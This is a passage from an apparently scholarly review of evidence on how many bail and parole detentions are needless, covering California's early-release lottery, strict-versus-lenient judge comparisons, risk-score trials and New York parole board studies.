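In three of the four, the people whom officials wanted to hold were clearly riskier. The ratios are large compared with the limits of 2 and 3 used in the earlier parole example, where a ratio of about 2.4 was enough to overturn the conclusion that most detentions were needless. But those limits applied to people with the same recorded features, and the ratios here are not adjusted for age, criminal record or supervision. Adjusting for these would probably lower the ratios, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

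Yet in all four groups, more than half of the people whom officials wanted to hold had no recorded failure. If harm is rare or the release threshold is low, an official can rank people well by risk and still hold many who would have done no harm.

Monahan's review also includes a more extreme result from California, where officials had labeled one parolee in five as potentially aggressive. Over the following year, the rate of violent crime was 3.1 per 1,000 in this group and 2.8 per 1,000 among the other parolees, which means 326 wrong predictions for every correct one. But a parole board had chosen to release all of these people. If it had kept the prisoners it feared most in prison, we can infer very little about those prisoners from this figure.

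### Violence that leads to no arrest

Monahan takes seriously the objection that many of the people these studies counted as harmless were violent and didn't get caught. A survey in eight American cities found that victims had reported only 40 to 50 percent of violent crimes to the police, and police made an arrest in only 27 percent of the robberies they knew about. If victims report robberies as often as other violent crimes, about one robbery in eight leads to an arrest.

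This matters less for people who offend often. Someone who commits five robberies, each with a one-in-eight chance of arrest, has roughly an even chance of being arrested at least once. The records mostly miss people who are violent once or twice.

In the Baxstrom research, adding hospital records to arrest records doubled the number of patients known to be violent, from 7 to 14, which gives some idea of how much violence arrest records can miss. If better records had doubled the number again, 28 of the 98 patients would have been violent and 70 harmless. For the New York defendants, doubling the rate of arrest for violence in the "dangerous" group would bring it to 27 percent. Undercounting on this scale would considerably lower the ratio of needless detentions to prevented harms, but most of the detentions would still have been needless.

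The conclusion is less secure for the Patuxent patients. If police records missed even one in six of those who reoffended, more than half of the patients who left directly against advice would have committed a new offense, though not necessarily a violent one.

### California's releases by lot

Prisoners who serve short terms usually differ in other ways from those who serve long ones. Florida released many prisoners early after *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), which required states to provide lawyers for defendants too poor to pay. A researcher compared some of them with prisoners released in the normal way. Berecochea, Jaman and Jones (1973), in *Time Served in Prison and Parole Outcome*, objected that the two groups differed systematically in time served and in the nature of their convictions, so nobody could attribute a difference in reoffending to early release alone. They raised the same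 objection to California's own research. In three earlier studies there, prisoners who served longer did either worse on parole or about the same, and the study that matched prisoners most closely found the smallest differences.

California therefore ran an experiment. Between March and August 1970, its parole board, the Adult Authority, set release dates for 4,866 men. For 2,282 of them, the date was at least six months away. The board removed 972 of these from the experiment, and researchers used random numbers to divide the other 1,310 into two groups. One group was released six months early, and the other served its full term. The researchers later dropped 172 men, for reasons such as death, escape or the loss of a parole date. That left 564 men in the early-release group, who had served an average of 31.3 months, and 574 in the full-term group, who had served an average of 37.9.

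Berecochea and Jaman (1981), in *Time Served in Prison and Parole Outcome*, the second report on the experiment, gave the results after two years.

| | Released six months early | Full term |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to prison within one year | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| Returned to prison within two years | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| Favorable record after two years | 52.6% | 60.5% |

Berecochea and Jaman concluded that California could cut prison terms by six months without a meaningful effect on reoffending, because the difference in returns to prison was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because with groups of this size the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in returns to a rise of about 9 percentage points. The gap in favorable records was larger, and an ordinary test would have put the probability of a gap that size arising by chance at less than 1 percent.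 The researchers declined to use such a test because they had thought of the comparison only after seeing the data. That is a good reason for caution, but not for treating the gap as zero.

Part of the difference may come from the men who were dropped. The full-term group lost 14.7 percent of its members and the early group 11.5 percent. Men in the full-term group had six more months to misbehave and lose their parole dates, so the group may have lost more of its highest-risk men before the follow-up began. If it had lost members at the same rate as the early group, it would have kept about 22 more men. If all 22 had returned to prison, its two-year rate would have been 25.4 percent, and most of the gap would disappear.

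In the first report, the researchers also looked for kinds of prisoner who did better or worse with a shorter term. They divided the men into 29 types and found a difference in outcomes for two. They had run 69 tests, which would produce three or four such results by chance alone.

The experiment can also be used to estimate what the men who served full terms would have done if released six months earlier, a question its designers didn't ask. Because chance alone decided who was released early, the early group's record shows roughly what the full-term group would have done in those six months. Within a year of release, courts had sent 34 of the 564 men in the early group (6 percent) back to prison for new crimes. Some of those crimes must have happened in the second half of the year, and some crimes from the first half may not yet have reached sentencing. But 73 percent of the early group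 did not return to prison for any reason within two years. By this estimate, for at least that share of the full-term group, the extra six months prevented nothing serious enough to return them to prison.

This is the cleanest measurement of a counterfactual outcome in any of these studies, because neither a judge nor a psychiatrist chose who went free. But the board had already decided to release every man in the experiment, so the results apply only to the last six months of a term, not to refusals of parole. The board had also excluded 43 percent of the men whose release dates were far enough away, including first-degree murderers, people it saw as especially violent and people whose release was likely to attract publicity. The remaining men were not an unusually safe group on paper, since their average score for predicted success on parole was about the same as that of the state's other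 parolees. Still, the results don't cover the prisoners whose failure the board feared most.

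## Estimates from bail courts that compare strict and lenient judges

California's lottery covered only men whom the board had already agreed to release. In bail courts, something close to a lottery decides which judge each defendant faces, strict or lenient, because the case often goes to whoever is on duty that day. Lenient judges release some people of the kind that strict judges detain, and the court can see how those people behave.

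Dershowitz compared two Washington judges in 1969, but had to assume that they saw similar defendants. When courts assign cases to judges almost at random, there is good reason to believe that assumption.

| | Released | Failed | Succeeded | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 72 | 10 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 | 65 | 20 |

If the cases were assigned at random, each judge saw about the same number of harmless people. A harmless person either succeeds after release or is jailed needlessly, so the strict judge, who had 7 fewer successes, made 7 more needless detentions. The other 3 of the strict judge's 10 extra detentions prevented failures.

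This subtraction gives the difference between the two judges' needless detentions, but not the total for either judge. Anywhere from 0 to 10 of the lenient judge's detentions could be needless, so the strict judge's total could be anywhere from 7 to 17. The net difference is still 7 if the judges disagree about who is dangerous and the strict judge frees a few people whom the lenient judge would have held.

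### Contraction step by step

Contraction, the method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2017, shows whether a risk model could have chosen the 10 extra detentions better.

1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. All of them have known outcomes.
2. Rank them by predicted risk, using a model trained on other cases.
3. Remove the riskiest people until 80 remain, which matches the strict judge's release rate. Suppose 6 of the 10 people removed had failed.
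4. Count the failures among the remaining 80. There are 12, compared with 15 for the strict judge.

The model's 10 detentions would have prevented 6 failures, and 4 would have been needless, compared with 7 of the strict judge's 10 extra detentions. A researcher can also stop removing people when the number of failures matches the strict judge's. If 3 of the 5 riskiest people failed, removing those 5 leaves 85 people released and 15 failures. The model would then have prevented as many failures as the strict judge with half as many extra detentions.

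Contraction only adds detentions to those the lenient judge made, so it doesn't require guessing how a detained person would have behaved if released. For the same reason, it can't show whether the lenient judge's 10 detentions were needless, or what would happen if a court released more than 90 percent of defendants. It also requires decision-makers who differ in leniency, so it can't be used for a parole board that decides every case as one body.

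Contraction assumes that the judges see similar defendants and affect their behavior only by releasing or detaining them. If the lenient judge also arranges better supervision, the supervision accounts for some of the successes. The 12 failures also reflect the lenient judge's choices as well as the model's. If that judge is unusually good at using facts missing from the data to spot dangerous people, the model might do worse without the judge's decisions.

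### Strict and lenient judges in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied contraction to release decisions for 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside about a quarter of the cases for a final check and used most of the rest to train a model on facts such as age, current charge and criminal record.

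The model predicted whether a released defendant would miss court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The study uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, so its main results are about missed court dates, not new offenses. Judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed court.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" compares judges in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorts them into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants and the strictest about 61 percent. The second most lenient group detained 6.6 more people per 100 defendants than the most lenient, and had 9.9 percent fewer missed court dates. It could have achieved the same reduction with only 2.8 more detentions per 100 by detaining the defendants with the highest predicted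 risk first. All of its extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third of them did.

On average, the four stricter groups of judges detained 13 more people per 100 defendants than the most lenient group and had 18.7 percent fewer missed court dates. Across all judges, about 11.3 of every 100 defendants missed court, which implies about 13 per 100 for the most lenient group. A reduction of 18.7 percent is then about 2.5 missed court dates per 100 defendants. By this rough estimate, about 10 of the 13 extra detentions, or four in five, were needless because those people would have come to court. With the model, the judges could have prevented the same 2.5 missed court dates with 6.3 extra detentions, about three in five of them needless. Some of the people counted here as needlessly detained might have committed new offenses if released.

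Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risk. They trained a model only on people those judges had released, and its predictions were about right for the people released by each of the four stricter groups of judges. If the most lenient judges had been better at spotting risk, the people they released would have been safer than their files suggested, and the model would have predicted too few failures among the people stricter judges released.

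Another of their results bears on the claim that officials see danger that a file doesn't show. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, then simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This "predicted judge" had no information about demeanor, but did much better than the real judges. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were mostly reacting to noise. Detaining someone because of a bad feeling may occasionally be right, but in New York such departures made decisions worse on the whole.

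### The worst-case bound

A court that followed the model fully would also have to release some people whom even lenient judges detained. To simulate this, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that detained people would have failed as often as released people with similar files. They tested how much their results depended on this assumption.

Suppose 100 defendants all have a predicted risk of 10 percent. Judges on average would release 75 of them, the most lenient judges would release 90, and the model would release all 100. About 7.5 of the 75 would fail. The most lenient judges would release another 15. Since their releases also fail at about the predicted rate, we can expect about 1.5 failures among these 15. No judge would release the last 10, so in the worst case all 10 would fail. Releasing all 100 would then lead to 19 failures instead of the predicted 10.

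In other words, the bound assumes that the most lenient judges never detain anyone needlessly. The model still does better than the judges.

| Result of following the model | Detained people behave like similar released people | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer missed court dates, with the same number detained | 24.7% | 14.4% |
| Fewer people detained, with the same number of missed court dates | about 42% | about 18.5% |

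The gains persist under different assumptions about detained people mainly because judges released many people who were very likely to miss court. They released almost half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear. These outcomes were observed, so the benefit of detaining such people does not depend on those assumptions.

The last row of the table gives the net reduction in the jail population that is possible if the court also detains some risky people whom judges now release. It is not an estimate of how much detention was needless. Many of the people who would remain in jail under the model would also have come to court. The simulation assumes that judges would follow the model in every case, which they don't do with existing scores.

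The researchers repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. In this sample, the model could reduce failures by 18.8 percent without more detention, or detention by 24.5 percent without more failures. These figures again assume that detained people would have behaved like similar released people.

### Omitted payoffs

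A judge might release a mother with a 40 percent risk of missing court because nobody else can look after her children, and detain a man with a 15 percent risk because his former partner is terrified of him. Both decisions look like mistakes if the only measure is the risk of missing court. Aims that this measure leaves out are called omitted payoffs. The worst-case bound does not protect against this problem, which concerns what judges value rather than how detained people would have behaved.

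Kleinberg and colleagues replied by checking two other aims that judges might have, one of which was preventing violence. If the court released as many people as before but chose them by their risk of missing court, arrests of released defendants for any new offense would fall by 11.1 percent and arrests for violent crimes by 15 percent. Both would fall because people who miss court are also more likely to be arrested. Using a model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery could reduce arrests for those crimes by 57.3 percent and still lead to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

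The other aim was racial equity. Under the judges' decisions, 88.9 percent of the people in jail belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 90.1 percent under the basic model. The researchers report that an adjusted version of the model could reduce both crime and racial disparity.

This reply is fairly strong for bail, where the law limits judges to predicting what a defendant will do, but it doesn't cover aims that the data don't measure, such as sparing the children in the example. Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose bail because judges there have few such aims, and that it would be "foolish" to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also weigh retribution, remorse and deterrence. Parole is closer to sentencing, because a board that refuses to release a low-risk prisoner may be prolonging a punishment rather than predicting a crime.

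### Extending the comparison to people nobody releases

To estimate the total number of needless detentions, researchers need to know how many defendants would fail if judges released everyone. Suppose three judges in the same court have these records.

| Release rate | Failure rate among the released | Failures per 100 cases | Possible failures per 100 if all were released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 7 | 7–37 |
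| 80% | 11% | 8.8 | 8.8–28.8 |
| 90% | 12% | 10.8 | 10.8–20.8 |

The last column gives the assumption-free bounds for each judge separately. Because the judges received their cases at random, all three ranges describe the same population, and the most lenient judge's range of 10.8 to 20.8 must also hold for the other two. The strictest judge detained 30 people per 100 cases and had 7 failures. Between 3.8 and 13.8 of those 30 would therefore have failed if released, so at least 16 of the detentions were needless. For the most lenient judge, anywhere from 0 to 10 detentions could have been needless.

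Extrapolation replaces the range with a single number. In this example, the failure rate rises by one point for every ten-point rise in the release rate. If that pattern continues, the failure rate will be 13 percent when judges release everyone. In that case, the strictest judge made 24 needless detentions and the most lenient made about 8.

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used this kind of extrapolation in 2022 to measure racial discrimination in New York's bail decisions, which required estimating the average risk of all defendants of each race, including those in jail. The method works if the pattern among judges continues up to full release. The few people whom no judge releases may be much more dangerous than the trend suggests, and the data can't rule this out. The estimate is more reliable when the most lenient judges release nearly everyone, because it then extends only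 slightly beyond the observed release rates.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, examines how much researchers can learn without extrapolating. The instrument here is the assignment of judges, which is close to random and affects who goes free. Older methods often also assume monotonicity, which means that if a strict judge would release someone, every more lenient judge would too. Statistical tests frequently reject this assumption. Kolesár and colleagues proved that assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow the bounds when the outcome of detention is already known, as it is for missed court dates and other pretrial misconduct.

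They applied their method to Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's New York data. Random assignment alone gave useful bounds for a policy of releasing everyone. The bounds suggest that people released under this policy would fail more often than those judges release now, so judges have at least some ability to pick out riskier people. The bounds on racial discrimination were only moderately wider than the extrapolated estimates and still showed discrimination.

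The results were much weaker for a more modest policy that requires the strictest 90 percent of judges to release as many people as the most lenient 10 percent. In the example above, the strictest judge would have to release 20 more people per 100. Those 20 could all be people the lenient judge also releases, or they could include some of the 10 the lenient judge detains. If strict judges choose only people whom nobody has released before, the records contain no information about what would happen.

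To narrow the bounds, Kolesár and colleagues set an upper limit on how often strict and lenient judges disagree, using data from São Paulo, where panels of judges rule on the same case. This gave informative bounds, assuming judges in New York disagree about as often as those in São Paulo. A court could avoid the problem by giving the strict judges' cases to the lenient judges, because the lenient judges' records already show what would happen.

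### A test for systematic mistakes

Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that can sometimes distinguish a judge's mistake about risk from a strong dislike of failures. It checks for a pair of decisions that no single release threshold could explain.

Suppose a judge releases 40 of 100 defendants who have missed court before, and 18 of the 40 fail. Their average risk was 45 percent, so the judge's threshold must be at least that high. The same judge detains 20 of 100 defendants who have never missed court, and 2 of the other 80 fail. More lenient judges release 96 of 100 such defendants, and 4 fail. Even if the remaining 4 would also fail, releasing everyone would lead to at most 8 failures per 100, so at most 6 of the judge's 20 detainees would have failed. The detainees' average risk was at most 30 percent, so the threshold can be no higher than that.

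No threshold can be both at least 45 percent and at most 30 percent. Private information can't explain the conflict, because the figures reflect how people behaved, not how risky they looked on paper. A different aim could explain it, such as caring more about failures by people who have never missed court. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance which characteristics could reasonably affect the threshold, and can detect mistakes only about the others. The test also can't detect a judge who is equally overcautious with everyone.

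### Overrides at a fixed release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who can override a risk score. The data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The score recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations (lenient overrides) and 12 percent of the recommendations to release (cautious overrides). Because the score recommended release far more often, there were slightly more cautious overrides (about 10 per 100 cases) than lenient ones (about 9).

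The count of cautious overrides includes defendants who couldn't pay the bail a judge had set, and the judge may not have intended to detain all of them. Court staff also recommended departing from the score in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

To find out whether overrides help, the researchers compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 fail. The researchers find the cutoff at which the score would also release 80. The judge detained some of the people the score would release, so their outcomes are missing, but other judges released many similar people. Extrapolating from those judges' releases, the researchers might estimate that 14 of the score's 80 would fail. The judge's overrides then caused 2 extra failed releases. They also caused 2 extra needless detentions, because the judge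 and the score release the same number of people, so each extra person who fails takes the place of someone who would not have.

On average, the failure rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the score. With 83 percent of defendants released, that is about 2 extra failed releases and 2 extra needless detentions per 100 cases. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the score and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

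These shares depend heavily on the extrapolation. Without assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. The researchers got similar results when they fitted the line in other ways, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants. The individual estimates are too imprecise to identify most of the good judges.

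The better judges seem to have used information that the score lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so strictness was unrelated to skill.

The comparison deliberately ignores strictness. A judge who detains twice as many people as the score recommends, but chooses them in order of their scores, gets the same result as the score and counts as making no mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence that judges often detain the wrong people, but it can't show that they detain too many. It also combines each judge's cautious and lenient overrides into one result, so a judge with a poor result may have made good overrides of one kind.

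In the study, less skilled judges became more likely to detain other defendants whom the score rated as low risk after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The failure rate among comparable released defendants did not detectably change. The judges had apparently reacted to a visible failure that carried almost no information about the people in front of them. This kind of reaction could drive a ratchet toward caution, but only if the effect lasted.

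### A randomized trial of a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) avoided extrapolation by analyzing a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for a case. The judge then either released the defendant on a signature, with no payment required, or set cash bail. The researchers could calculate the PSA's recommendation whether or not the judge saw it.

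| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA release, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| PSA cash bail, judge release | 20.7% | 17.1% |

The subtraction used for strict and lenient judges also works in a trial that randomizes whether the judge sees the score. Randomization gives the two groups about the same share of harmless people, so if successful releases rise from 60 to 63 per 100 when the judge sees the score, needless cash bail must fall by 3 per 100. The trial can't show whether it fell from 20 to 17 or from 5 to 2. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption could fail if a judge tells defendants what the score predicted. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce the chance that one case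 influenced another.

In a commentary on the study, D'Amour shows that a court can compare total harm between groups using only each group's release rate and failures. If a failed release is four times as bad as a needless detention, the change in total harm is five times the change in failures minus the change in releases. A score that leads to 5 more releases and 1 more failure per 100 cases would leave total harm unchanged, because 4 fewer needless detentions offset the failure. D'Amour uses lending to show why both errors should count, since a lender's loss from a default is visible but the harm to a wrongly refused applicant is not.

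Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They also found that following the PSA in every case would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have done no harm.

This result appears to conflict with those from New York and the mid-Atlantic city because the studies measured different things. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and the judge required it in about 25 percent. A rule that much stricter will produce more needless cash bail even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate fixed. The Dane County study therefore shows that the PSA's recommendations were too strict if the two errors are equally bad, but not whether the judge was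 better at ranking defendants.

### What the trial can show about cautious overrides

To evaluate what would happen if the court always followed the score, researchers need outcomes for people whom the judge detained but would have released by following the score. These cases are the cautious overrides, and D'Amour points out that all of the uncertainty comes from them.

Combining the two groups in the trial reduces the uncertainty a little. Suppose the score would release 100 people in each group. In the first group, the judge releases 85 of them, of whom 75 succeed and 10 fail. In the second, the judge releases 82, of whom 70 succeed and 12 fail. Together, the groups show that at least 75 of the 100 would succeed if released and at least 12 would fail, which leaves 13 unknown. The first group alone would leave 15 unknown, and the second 18. Combining the groups also improves on contraction,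 which compares the score only with the most lenient decision-maker.

Researchers can apply the subtraction to only the people whom the PSA recommended releasing. The judge required cash bail from 14.9 percent of them without seeing the score and from 11.4 percent after seeing it. Any rise in successful releases within this group would equal the fall in needless cautious overrides. But the 3.4-point drop in cash bail could be due to chance, and the total number of needless cautious overrides would remain unknown. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, so requiring it needlessly does not always lead to detention.

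Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a clearer effect in a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone may expect less blame if the release turns out badly. If so, judges make some cautious decisions because they fear blame, not because they believe the defendant is dangerous.

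### The Utah trial and the triage score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where cautious overrides were much more common. Among people the PSA recommended for release, judges required cash bail from about 80 percent when they didn't see the score and about 72 percent when they did.

Among people recommended for release by a score the judge did not see, 14 percent of those given cash bail were arrested or cited for a new offense within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those released without it. The judges may therefore have picked out somewhat riskier people. But time in jail may have lowered the first group's rate, and cash bail may have raised it by making some people more likely to reoffend. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw figures can't show how often the judges were right.

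The paper proposes judging decisions by what would happen under each option, not only by what would happen after release. Suppose two men each have a 30 percent chance of arrest if released without cash bail. Cash bail would lower the chance to 5 percent for the first man and make no difference for the second. They would get the same risk score, but a "triage score" would favor cash bail only for the first. The framework divides defendants into those who would not be arrested either way, those whose arrest cash bail would prevent, those whose arrest it would cause, and those who would be arrested either way. A court can then rate how harmful each decision is for each group, counting regret over a needless detention as a harm. The paper develops the method but does not build a triage score for courts to use.

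This approach could estimate the total number of needless cautious overrides, which the Dane County method can't do, but it assumes there are no unobservables. That assumption is unusually plausible in Utah because judges there made their first decision from written files without seeing the defendant, and the researchers obtained those files, including the police officers' sworn accounts of each arrest. They used a language model to turn these accounts into data, so the analysis could adjust for details such as a threatening remark. The estimate could still be wrong if the language model missed details that influenced the judge, or if judges almost never released certain kinds of people.

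## Estimates from parole board records

Many parole boards refuse most of the people they consider, so far more outcomes are missing from their records than from those of bail judges, who release most defendants. New York's board granted just under 20 percent of requests between 2012 and 2015, so the assumption-free range for the failure rate is about 80 percentage points wide. The Virginia Parole Board considered 2,609 prisoners in 2025 and granted parole to 32, so its range would be almost 99 points wide.

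Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, tried to narrow the range for New York. They trained a model on men the board had released and tested it on men who resembled those the board had refused but who went free anyway. They couldn't use contraction because their data didn't identify the board members at each hearing.

### Who the board released

New York courts give some prisoners a sentence with a minimum and a maximum, such as 15 years to life. The parole board hears the case shortly before the minimum ends, and a prisoner who is refused can wait up to two years for another hearing. From 2012 to 2015, 19,713 men had hearings. The board granted parole to 4,561 of them, of whom 4,168 left prison, and it refused parole 18,794 times.

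The researchers trained their model on the 4,168 men, using 91 facts about each, such as age, sentence, time served and arrest history. It predicted whether police would arrest a man within three years for any offense and, separately, for a violent felony. Given one man who was later arrested and one who wasn't, the model rated the first as riskier 79 percent of the time for any offense and 72 percent of the time for violent felonies. Guessing would give 50 percent in both cases.

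In the available data, the men the board refused looked much like the men it released. Within three years of release, 31 percent of those released were arrested, and 6.9 percent were arrested for a violent felony. Laqueur and Copus estimate that these rates would have been 35 and 8 percent if the board had released everyone, which implies about 36 and 8 percent for the men it refused. Either the board was barely sorting people by risk, or it was using information missing from the data.

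### Second hearings

To look for such facts, the researchers first examined 3,642 men who were refused parole and then had a second hearing before the end of 2015. A separate model, trained to predict the board's decisions, estimated that these men had an average chance of release of 20 percent at the first hearing. At the second hearing, the board released 24 percent of them. If it had first refused them because of something damning that the data omitted, such as the details of the crime, it should have released far fewer than 20 percent, because those details would still have been in the file.

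This is fairly weak evidence. A board that sees the first refusal as part of the punishment will release more people the second time, and that increase could conceal the effect of a damning fact. Some of the men may also have changed in the two years between hearings. Laqueur and Copus reply that the men with the best predicted chances of release at the first hearing were also released most often at the second, which would be odd if their true chances had been close to zero. But their true chances could still have been moderately lower than predicted. We also can't tell from second hearings whether a hidden fact had anything to do with crime.

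### Men who left at the end of their sentences

A better test comes from 6,784 men whom the board refused to parole but who later left prison because their sentences expired. This group is seven times as large as the group of Baxstrom patients. The model predicted that 9 percent would be arrested for a violent felony within three years, and 11.7 percent were. Its predictions for arrests of any kind were about right.

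The men were therefore slightly more violent than their records suggested, with odds of a violent arrest about 1.3 times the predicted odds. Without adjustment for their records, their odds were about 1.8 times those of the men the board released, so recorded facts such as age and criminal history account for roughly half of the difference. About 6,000 of the 6,784 men had no arrest for a violent felony.

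Supervision could explain some of the remaining difference if parole officers prevent violence among the men the board releases. Brinkman, Jordan and Neal (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *The Impacts of Parole Supervision*. They studied an Illinois reform that shortened supervision and found fewer returns to prison for breaking parole rules but no change in returns for new crimes.

An older count from New York also suggests that the board's choices had little to do with risk. *Releases 1995* (Kellam, 1999) reported that people released by the board returned to custody within three years about as often as people who left on a conditional release date, which the sentence determines. But most of those returns were for parole violations rather than new sentences, so the count is a poor measure of crime.

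The expiry test leaves out anyone serving life, because a life sentence never expires. It also leaves out men who still had a long time to serve in early 2016, and covers only about 42 percent of the men the board refused. Leaving out life sentences matters because the model predicts very low risk for many of these prisoners. Men with no maximum sentence made up almost three in ten of those released, and only 4 percent of them had a violent felony arrest. A board that released the lowest-risk men first would release many more such prisoners, but the evidence that they are safe comes entirely from those the board chose to free.

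### The rise in releases in 2017

New York's parole release rate rose to 31 percent in 2017. Newspapers had criticized the board the year before, and the governor appointed six new members and declined to reappoint three others. The prisoners who came up for parole had about the same recorded characteristics as those in 2016, so the earlier board would probably have denied parole to many of the men released in 2017.

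| Group | Outcome | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, then freed at expiry (6,784 men) | Violent felony arrest within three years | 9% | 11.7% |
| Released in 2017 (1,998 men) | Any arrest within one year | 15% | 17.6% |
| Released in 2017 (1,998 men) | Violent felony arrest within one year | 3% | 3% |

The overall gap of 2.6 points understates the problem because it is averaged over everyone released. If the release rate rises from 20 to 31 percent, about 35 percent of those released would not have been released at the lower rate. If they account for the whole gap, about 22 percent of them were arrested, which is 1.5 times the predicted rate.

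Laqueur and Copus are too confident in concluding from the last row that there was no selective labels problem for violent crime. Three percent of 1,998 is only about 60 men. With so few arrests, the additional men could have had a violent arrest rate up to about 70 percent higher than predicted without the difference being distinguishable from chance. The test also includes no outcomes for the 69 percent of cases in which the board still refused parole.

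### What the board could have done instead

Because the risks measured in the tests were 30 and 50 percent above the predictions, the researchers repeated their calculations with higher risks for the men who were refused parole, up to double the prediction. For violent arrests in the expiry group, doubling the risk would multiply the odds by about 2.2. The researchers then ranked all the men by risk and simulated releasing those with the lowest risk first.

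| 2015 | Actual | Predictions right | Risk of refused men doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest, at the same release rate | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, at the same release rate | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Release rate, at the same arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |

Even with doubled risks, the board could have replaced 62 percent of the men it released with safer ones. The researchers also estimate that it could have eliminated racial differences in release rates while keeping almost all of the possible increase in releases.

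By 2018, the board was releasing 43 percent. Laqueur and Copus estimate that this rate could have almost doubled if the predictions were right, or risen by almost half if the refused men's risks were double those predicted. They also found that the board could have kept its 2018 release rate with fewer arrests. Three years had not yet passed, so these results compare the simulated releases with predicted rather than observed arrests.

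A measure of all violent felonies would obscure any focus by the board on the worst crimes, but there is no sign that the board was especially good at avoiding murders. Of the 4,168 released men, 21 were later arrested for murder. The researchers also selected the same number of men with the lowest predicted risk of violence from those released on parole or at expiry, and 14 of them were arrested for murder. The difference of seven could easily be chance.

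The arrest rate here is the share of released men who are arrested. If the board releases four times as many men and the arrest rate stays the same, police will make about four times as many arrests among them. The next table applies the 2015 rates to 1,000 requests for parole.

| | Actual | Predictions right | Risk of refused men doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men released | 200 | 800 | 490 |
| Men with a violent felony arrest | 12 | 48 | 29 |
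| Men with any arrest | 66 | 264 | 162 |

If the predictions are right, the board would prevent 564 needless detentions, but 36 more men would be arrested for violent crimes, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Doubling the risks does not change the ratio, because the simulation holds the arrest rate fixed. If any arrest counts as a failure, the ratio is only about 2 to 1. Someone who thinks a failed release is five times as bad as a needless detention would therefore favor the extra releases if only violent arrests count as failures, but not if all arrests do.

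Some of the extra arrests would happen later anyway, since many prisoners who are refused parole get out within a few years. The figure of 80 percent isn't comparable with the results from New York City's bail courts, because Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of failures fixed.

### Whether risk falls after a refusal

A man who is harmless when his sentence expires may have been dangerous when the board refused him. Laqueur and Copus reply that the typical wait between refusal and release was only about nine months and that the men were 38 on average, well past the age when offending falls fastest. If their violent arrest rate had been 18 percent at the hearing, double the prediction, it would have had to fall to 11.7 percent in those nine months. They also found that men who waited longer were no less likely to be arrested. This is weak evidence, because men with longer waits may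 have been riskier to begin with.

LaForest-Tucker (2024), in the preliminary draft *Parole Supervision on the Margins*, found evidence that risk can fall even over a short wait. Pennsylvania assigns parole interviewers almost at random, and some are more lenient than others. In borderline cases, being refused parole kept people in prison for about 10 more months, and they were less likely to be arrested in their first year out than similar people who got parole. This may be because they were older or because they had benefited from prison programs.

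Other evidence conflicts with this. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) studied Israeli judges, who granted parole less often the more cases they had heard since their last break. Prisoners who got parole because of this timing were less likely to return to prison. The estimated effect is suspiciously large, a drop of 8 percentage points in the return rate for each month of earlier release. Since 42 percent of prisoners returned, release five months earlier would prevent almost all returns. Critics have also questioned whether the order of cases is arbitrary. But if the direction of the effect is right, outcomes after release at sentence expiry overstate the risk of release at the time of the hearing.

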